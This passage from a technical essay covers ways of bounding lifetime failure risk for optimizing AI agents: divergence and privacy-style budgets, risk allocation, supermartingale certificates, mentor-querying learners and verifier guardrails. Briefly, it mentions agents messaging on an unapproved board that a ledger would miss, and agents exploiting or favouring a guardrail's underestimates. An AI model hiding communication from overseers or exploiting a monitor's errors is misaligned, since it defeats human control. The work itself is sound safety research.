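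PrivateKube unlocks the budget gradually so that early jobs can't use all of it. With 10 nats and 20 expected jobs, each new job would unlock 0.5 nats. Luo and colleagues proved that any of the first 20 jobs gets its budget immediately if it requests 0.5 nats or less. A job that requests 1.5 nats may wait a long time, because if every later job takes its full 0.5, the unlocked balance never rises above the 0.5 that the large job unlocked. In their experiments, this scheduler let more jobs run than simpler rules did, with slightly longer delays.

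Fairness can also waste budget. Suppose ten accounts each hold 1 unit. One job needs 0.5 units from every account, and ten other jobs each need 0.6 units from a different account. PrivateKube's rule favours the job whose largest demand is smallest, so it runs the one large job and leaves too little for any of the other ten. *DPack* (2022) describes this conflict between fairness and efficiency, and schedules privacy budgets for efficiency.

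Reserved budget sits idle until the job that reserved it uses or returns it, so a stalled job can block others. PrivateKube can reclaim the reservation if a job fails, but it assumes that programmers and their programs follow the rules. A single program that registered as 20 small jobs could unlock and take the whole budget.

Optimizers have an advantage here, because the log ratio of a group's run is exactly the sum of the log ratios of its actions. After each choice, an agent under a max-divergence budget can return to the budget the difference between the largest log ratio it might have used and the one it did use. For best-of-10 sampling, the agent reserves 2.30 nats per choice and uses 1.40 on average. A total of 230 nats therefore covers about 164 choices instead of 100, and the bound still holds on every run. To calculate the difference, the agent needs to know how its chosen option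 ranks among everything the base policy might do. A quantilizer with a clean cutoff has nothing to return, since all its actions have the same log ratio.

### Separate budgets for separate effects

If two agents can't affect the same things, they may not need to share a budget. *Cookie Monster* (Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2024) used this idea in an earlier design for measuring adverts. Each device keeps a separate budget for each advertiser and each period, such as a week. A measurement uses no budget for any period in which the device showed no relevant adverts. In tests, this made measurements 1.16 to 2.88 times as accurate as those from a comparable version of Google's system. A rival design with a central budget for each advertiser used it up very early.

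The delivery firm could give each of its 20 districts a max-divergence budget of ln 10. If nothing in one district affects another, an accident within a district becomes at most ten times as likely. Agents don't have to wait for other districts and can't use up their budgets. But a harm that requires something unusual in all 20 districts at once could become 10²⁰ times as likely, as it could under a single ledger with the combined budget.

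The hard part is showing that the effects are separate. Districts might share a supplier, a power grid or a stretch of motorway. *Cookie Monster* proved its guarantee for separate accounts by treating each person's data as fixed, and *Big Bird* showed that the guarantee fails once one advertiser's results can change the data another measures. The guarantee still holds if every advertiser has separate data and no shared limit blocks a request, but *Big Bird* describes this as almost certainly unattainable in practice. Separate weekly budgets have a similar weakness. In the reservoir example, the water that a policy adds in one week is still there in the next.

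### A ledger for optimization

All of these ledgers track privacy loss. It is unclear whether anyone has built one that tracks how far a group of AI agents has moved from a base policy. *Anchored Decoding* keeps a running balance of KL divergence, but only for one model writing one text.

A ledger for a group would need the probability of every action under both the optimized and the base policy. It would also need a reliable list of the agents, a record of everything they tell each other, and a count of the results that people discard before keeping the best. Competing companies would have to share some of this information if their agents interact. The record of communication could easily be incomplete. For example, a ledger that covered only approved channels would have missed the messages on the board that OpenAI's agents used.

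## Proving a bound on failure over a whole run

A divergence budget limits how much more likely a failure becomes than under the base policy. Some researchers want a more direct guarantee, a proof that the chance of failure stays below a stated number. In their proposals, a *verifier* checks each action against a world model and allows it only if its chance of causing a failure is at most some small ε.

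By the union bound, the chance of any failure in T decisions is at most Tε. If failures are independent, the exact chance is 1 − (1 − ε)^T, which approaches certainty as T grows, however small ε is. With ε at one in a million, a system has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million decisions, and a 99.995% chance in ten million. (Failures that tend to happen together make at least one failure less likely.)

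If an operator accepts a 1% lifetime risk over a million decisions, the union bound requires an ε of 10⁻⁸. Assuming independence raises the permitted ε by only 0.5%. Confirming such a figure by testing isn't realistic, since 95% confidence would take about 300 million trials without a failure, and it therefore has to come from a model.

A fixed ε cannot cover a run of unlimited length. A designer can instead make the permitted risk shrink over time, find a single quantity that limits the whole run, or halt the system once it has used up its total risk allowance.

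### Sharing out a fixed total

If decision t fails with probability at most δ_t, the chance of at least one failure in a run is at most the sum of the δ_t. If that sum stays finite over an endless run, it gives a bound for a run of any length. For example, δ_t = 0.01/(t(t+1)) adds up to exactly 1% over an endless run, because 1/(t(t+1)) equals 1/t − 1/(t+1). The allowed failure probability is 0.5% for the first decision, about one in a million for the hundredth, and 10⁻¹⁴ for the millionth.

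How much extra margin this requires depends on the world model. Suppose a vehicle has to stay clear of a wall, and its position error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. A risk of 0.5% requires a planned gap of 26 centimetres, and a risk of 10⁻¹⁴ requires about 77 centimetres. If the error instead exceeds x centimetres with probability 1/x³, the same reduction in risk increases the gap from 6 centimetres to 464 metres. Nobody has enough data to check a probability of 10⁻¹⁴ directly, so the required gap depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

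In control engineering, a *chance constraint* is a limit on the probability of breaking a rule. *Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams, 2008) explains the two main kinds using the example of a racing car. An individual constraint limits the chance of hitting a wall at one instant, while a joint constraint limits the chance of a crash anywhere between start and finish. An operator usually wants a joint constraint, but it is hard to calculate. The union bound replaces it with individual constraints whose limits add up to the permitted total.

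An earlier method gave every instant the same share of the allowed risk. Ono and Williams instead distribute the risk to where it helps most, which they call *risk allocation*. Suppose a lap has 100 instants and a total limit of 1%. With equal shares of 0.01%, the planner must keep a gap of 37 centimetres throughout. But if the fastest line comes near the wall only at two corners, the planner can give each corner nearly 0.5%, which reduces the gap there to 26 centimetres. Instants when the car is at least a metre from the wall need almost no share, because the risk is below 10⁻²³.

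The algorithm starts by giving each constraint an equal share of risk and finds the best plan. It then moves risk from the constraints that don't limit the plan to those that do, and plans again. No round makes the plan worse. The method assumes a linear system with normally distributed disturbances of known size.

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) extended the approach to routes with obstacles and flexible schedules. In its example, passengers in a small automated aircraft fly from Provincetown to Bedford, Massachusetts, and set a limit of 0.001% on the chance of entering a storm or no-fly zone.

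Such a limit covers one plan. Predictive controllers make a new plan whenever new measurements arrive, and many still use the union bound within each plan, as in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026). If each plan were allowed a 1% chance of failure, the bound after 100 plans would be 100%. To cover the whole run, the plans have to share one total allowance, just as rounds of training do.

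### A certificate with no time limit

When danger builds up gradually, a designer can sometimes avoid adding up risks at all. A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never higher than its current value. For a supermartingale W that is never negative, *Ville's inequality* gives

P(W ever reaches λ) ≤ E[W₀]/λ.

*Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) traces the result to Ville's 1939 work. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* explains a closely related inequality using the example of a financial market. If a share's price never rises on average, nobody can expect a profit from buying it and selling only if the price has grown c-fold, so the chance of c-fold growth can't exceed 1/c.

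A *stochastic barrier certificate* is a function of the state that behaves like W and is at least λ in every unsafe state. Suppose an operator drains a reservoir after a storm. Each hour, the level falls by 10 centimetres with probability 0.6 or rises by 10 centimetres with probability 0.4. The job starts with the water one metre above normal and ends when it is back to normal. The dam overflows at three metres. Let x be the height above normal in steps of 10 centimetres, and let W = 1.5ˣ. The expected value of W an hour later is

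0.4 × 1.5W + 0.6 × W/1.5 = 0.6W + 0.4W = W.

W starts at 1.5¹⁰ and would be 1.5³⁰ if the dam overflowed. The chance of a flood is therefore at most 1.5⁻²⁰, or 1 in 3,300, however long the job takes. The actual chance is about 1 in 3,400.

To keep this guarantee, a verifier only has to check that each action doesn't raise the expected value of W. The system can choose any action that passes. So a rule for single decisions can protect a whole run if it limits every step towards danger, including steps that can't cause a failure by themselves. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) uses Ville's inequality in this way to bound the chance that a system stays safe at all times.

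A suitable W can be hard to find, and sometimes none exists. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) notes that the supermartingale condition can be too restrictive. Suppose the reservoir stays in use after the job, and water at its normal level stays there with probability 0.6 instead of falling. A flood is then certain to happen eventually, so no certificate can give a useful lifetime bound.

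A *c-martingale* allows the expected value of W to rise by up to c at each step, but its bound, (W₀ + cT)/λ, covers only a fixed number of steps T. In this example c is 0.2, so the chance of a flood is at most 0.9% in the first year, and the bound grows by about the same amount every year. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) reports that the research literature likewise uses Ville's inequality for unlimited time and c-martingales for a fixed period.

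### Stopping when the allowance runs out

A verifier can also keep a running total of the risks it certifies and block any action that would take the total above Δ. Privacy accounting uses similar filters. The chance of failure over the run is the average, over all possible runs, of the summed risks of the actions taken. If that sum never exceeds Δ, its average can't either. This holds even if the system chooses each action after seeing earlier results. With a Δ of 1%, the system could take 50 actions certified at 10⁻⁴ and five million certified at 10⁻⁹.

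Once the allowance is used up, the system has to stop, return to the base policy or ask a person. Stopping may be dangerous, as for a van in the middle of a motorway, so the designer has to reserve some of the allowance for reaching a safe place. Returning to the base policy means accepting that policy's accident rate. Asking a person makes the run as safe as that person's decisions, but a system that always has to ask doesn't save any work.

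### Learning agents that ask for help

Several theorems give lifetime guarantees for agents that start out ignorant and ask for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to explain why these agents need help. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no other information can't tell which is which, so no strategy can guarantee that it does well.

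The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* selects its most probable world models until their combined probability reaches β. It then follows the plan with the best worst-case reward among those models. If every plan has a worst case of zero, a mentor chooses the action. The mentor also takes over when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than the agent would.

As with Golden Handcuffs, the safety proof relies on a candidate model that matches the true world until some new event E and then gives the worst reward forever, in this case zero. If this model starts with weight w_E, the chance that the agent ever takes the action that makes E happen for the first time is at most

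(1 − β)/w_E.

The proof applies the share-price inequality to the agent's beliefs. The inverse of the true world's weight behaves like the share price, so the weight is unlikely ever to fall to a tiny fraction of its starting value. Until E happens, the model with zero reward keeps a constant weight relative to the true world, so the agent is likely to keep considering it. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the run. If w_E is one in a million and the acceptable risk is 1%, the agent may ignore only 10⁻⁸ of its belief.

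This guarantee holds only if the true world is among the candidate models, the true rewards stay above some positive minimum, and a program can recognize E with limited computation. Users must also trust the mentor not to cause E. In the bridge example, the theorem would allow the agent to choose 29 crossings and the mentor, driving normally, to choose the 30th. In the long run the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks, but there is no proven bound on how long this takes. The agent can be computed only with very simple sets of models.

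Cohen and colleagues proved a different lifetime result for the pessimistic imitator. When the imitator asks the demonstrator with probability θ, the answers add to each action's probability at most θ times the probability the demonstrator would usually give it. So while the true demonstrator is among the models the imitator keeps, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the demonstrator acted alone. Because the sum of θ³ has a proven limit, the KL divergence between the imitator and the demonstrator over the first t steps stays below a multiple of t^(2/3). The average per step goes to zero, but the total can keep growing.

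Under the same condition, Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of any event the demonstrator would be unlikely to cause, but this bound is extremely weak. Even for a single step, with the settings of the travel-agent example, the bound falls below 100% only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is less than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁶). The theorem also assumes that an action has the same consequences whether the imitator or the demonstrator takes it.

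Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure success over the whole run and don't use a list of candidate worlds. Let μ_t be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds is the product μ₁μ₂…μ_T. Most learning theory only requires the average loss per round to approach zero, which is too weak here. For example, a risk of 1/√T per round approaches zero as T grows, but in a run of 10,000 rounds it is 1% per round, and the chance of surviving the whole run is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

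Their first theorem shows that if the agent asks the mentor for help in only a vanishing share of rounds, there are problems in which the mentor never causes a catastrophe and the agent almost certainly does. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so advice about one section doesn't help with the others. With 10,000 sections, a wrong action might cause a catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average. But an agent that has asked about few of the sections guesses wrong about half the time, so over a million rounds its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is around one in 100,000 or less.

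The positive theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for standard methods to learn. It also assumes *local generalization*, meaning that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, which limits how often it makes mistakes. Before taking an action, it asks for help if it hasn't seen the mentor take that action in a similar situation, which limits how much harm each mistake can do. As T grows, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

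The bounds improve slowly over more rounds if describing a situation takes many numbers. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give an extra risk of 1% and 100,000 questions from the agent if one number is enough. With ten numbers, they give an extra risk of 52% and 720,000 questions.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in worlds where some mistakes are permanent. It compares the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that enters "Hell" therefore gets no credit for doing as well as possible there.

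### Bounding the harm from each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that rejects an agent's risky actions even though the true theory of the world is unknown. The paper compares it to a committee whose members all have theories that fit the data, one of which is correct. If even the most worried member thinks an action is safe enough, so does the member with the correct theory.

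The guardrail keeps theories by the same rule as the pessimistic imitator, with a cutoff α, and uses the highest risk any of them predicts as its estimate. If α is below δ times the true theory's starting weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never too low for any action.

The estimates therefore stay valid for a lifetime, but each one covers only the harm from a single action. If the guardrail accepts every action with an estimated risk of at most C, the chance of harm in T actions can be as high as δ + TC. A 1% limit over a million actions could be met with a δ of 0.5% and a C of 5 × 10⁻⁹. Alternatively, the guardrail could add up its estimates and stop when the total reaches Δ, which would limit the risk of the whole run to δ + Δ.

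The experiments show that risk accumulates even with a perfect model. They used a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. Each episode lasts up to 25 steps and ends early if the machine explodes. One guardrail was given the true theory, which it wouldn't have in practice. It prevented nearly all explosions when C was small enough, but explosions were common when C was 0.1. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

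The guardrail without access to the true theory was very sensitive to α. When α was close to zero, it rejected almost every action, so the agent survived but got little reward. When α was close to one, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Its estimates were high enough more often than the theorem requires, but mainly for the safer actions. For actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. Those actions also tended to have high rewards, so an agent seeking reward would favour them.

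The theorem assumes that the true theory has a nonzero starting weight. A practical version would replace the exact calculation with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues describe ensuring that the agent hasn't learned to exploit the network's errors as an open problem.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a broader family of such designs. Bengio and colleagues describe each as having a world model, a safety specification of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier. The paper argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems meet safety guarantees.

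In this framework, a verifier may check one action or a whole policy, and the specification sets the time span. If the specification covers only the next minute, the risks add up as Tε. A specification of "less than 1% over ten years" would cover a whole deployment, but the world model would then have to predict ten years of consequences, including how people respond.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has pursued these ideas since 2024 in a £59 million programme. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could control systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees, and to build support for deploying powerful AI only through a verifying "gatekeeper". *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA stopped choosing a team to develop specialized AI for this work because it expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary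 abilities soon.

The revised programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), turns to open-source tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs. One reason it gives is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. The programme ends in late 2027.

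For software, these methods can avoid accumulation altogether. A proof that a program handles every possible input correctly covers every run, so there is no ε to add up. But the proof doesn't cover later decisions by the AI agent that wrote the program. For systems that involve chance, Ammann mentions specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, and certificates based on supermartingales. Such a certificate could cover a lifetime, but if a verifier only compared each action with doing nothing from that point on, the extra risks would still add up.

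### When the model is wrong

Each of these proofs holds only if its model or its list of candidates is right, and small errors can matter a lot. In the reservoir example, if the true chance of a rise each hour is 0.45 instead of 0.40, the chance of a flood is 1 in 64, about 50 times the certified limit. Ammann observes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine them carefully.

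Optimization makes this worse. Ono and colleagues note that an optimal plan typically pushes against its limits, leaving no margin for error. Suppose a vehicle passes a wall a million times, each time with a gap of 56 centimetres and a modelled collision risk of 10⁻⁸. If the true standard deviation of its position is 15 centimetres instead of 10, the vehicle will hit the wall about 92 times. Drivers who habitually leave a metre would have a total risk of about 1 in 76,000 with the same error. An optimizer that chooses among many plans also tends to pick the ones whose risk the model underestimates most.

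Ammann proposes monitoring systems as they run to check whether observations still fit the model. This can reveal a wrong standard deviation fairly quickly. It is much less useful for a failure that is impossible under the model and happens only once.

A limit on optimization can cover part of this gap. Suppose a run of the base policy has a probability η of reaching any situation in which the certified risk is too low. If the optimized policy has a whole-run max divergence of at most D, and its certified risks never total more than Δ, then

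P(failure) ≤ Δ + e^D × η.

People can estimate η by watching the base policy if they can recognize the model's errors. If 30,000 runs contained no errors, they could be 95% confident that η is below 10⁻⁴. With a D of ln 10, the second term would then be at most 0.1%. But some errors are very hard to recognize. If a model estimates a one-in-a-million risk as one in a billion, its predictions will look correct in almost every run.
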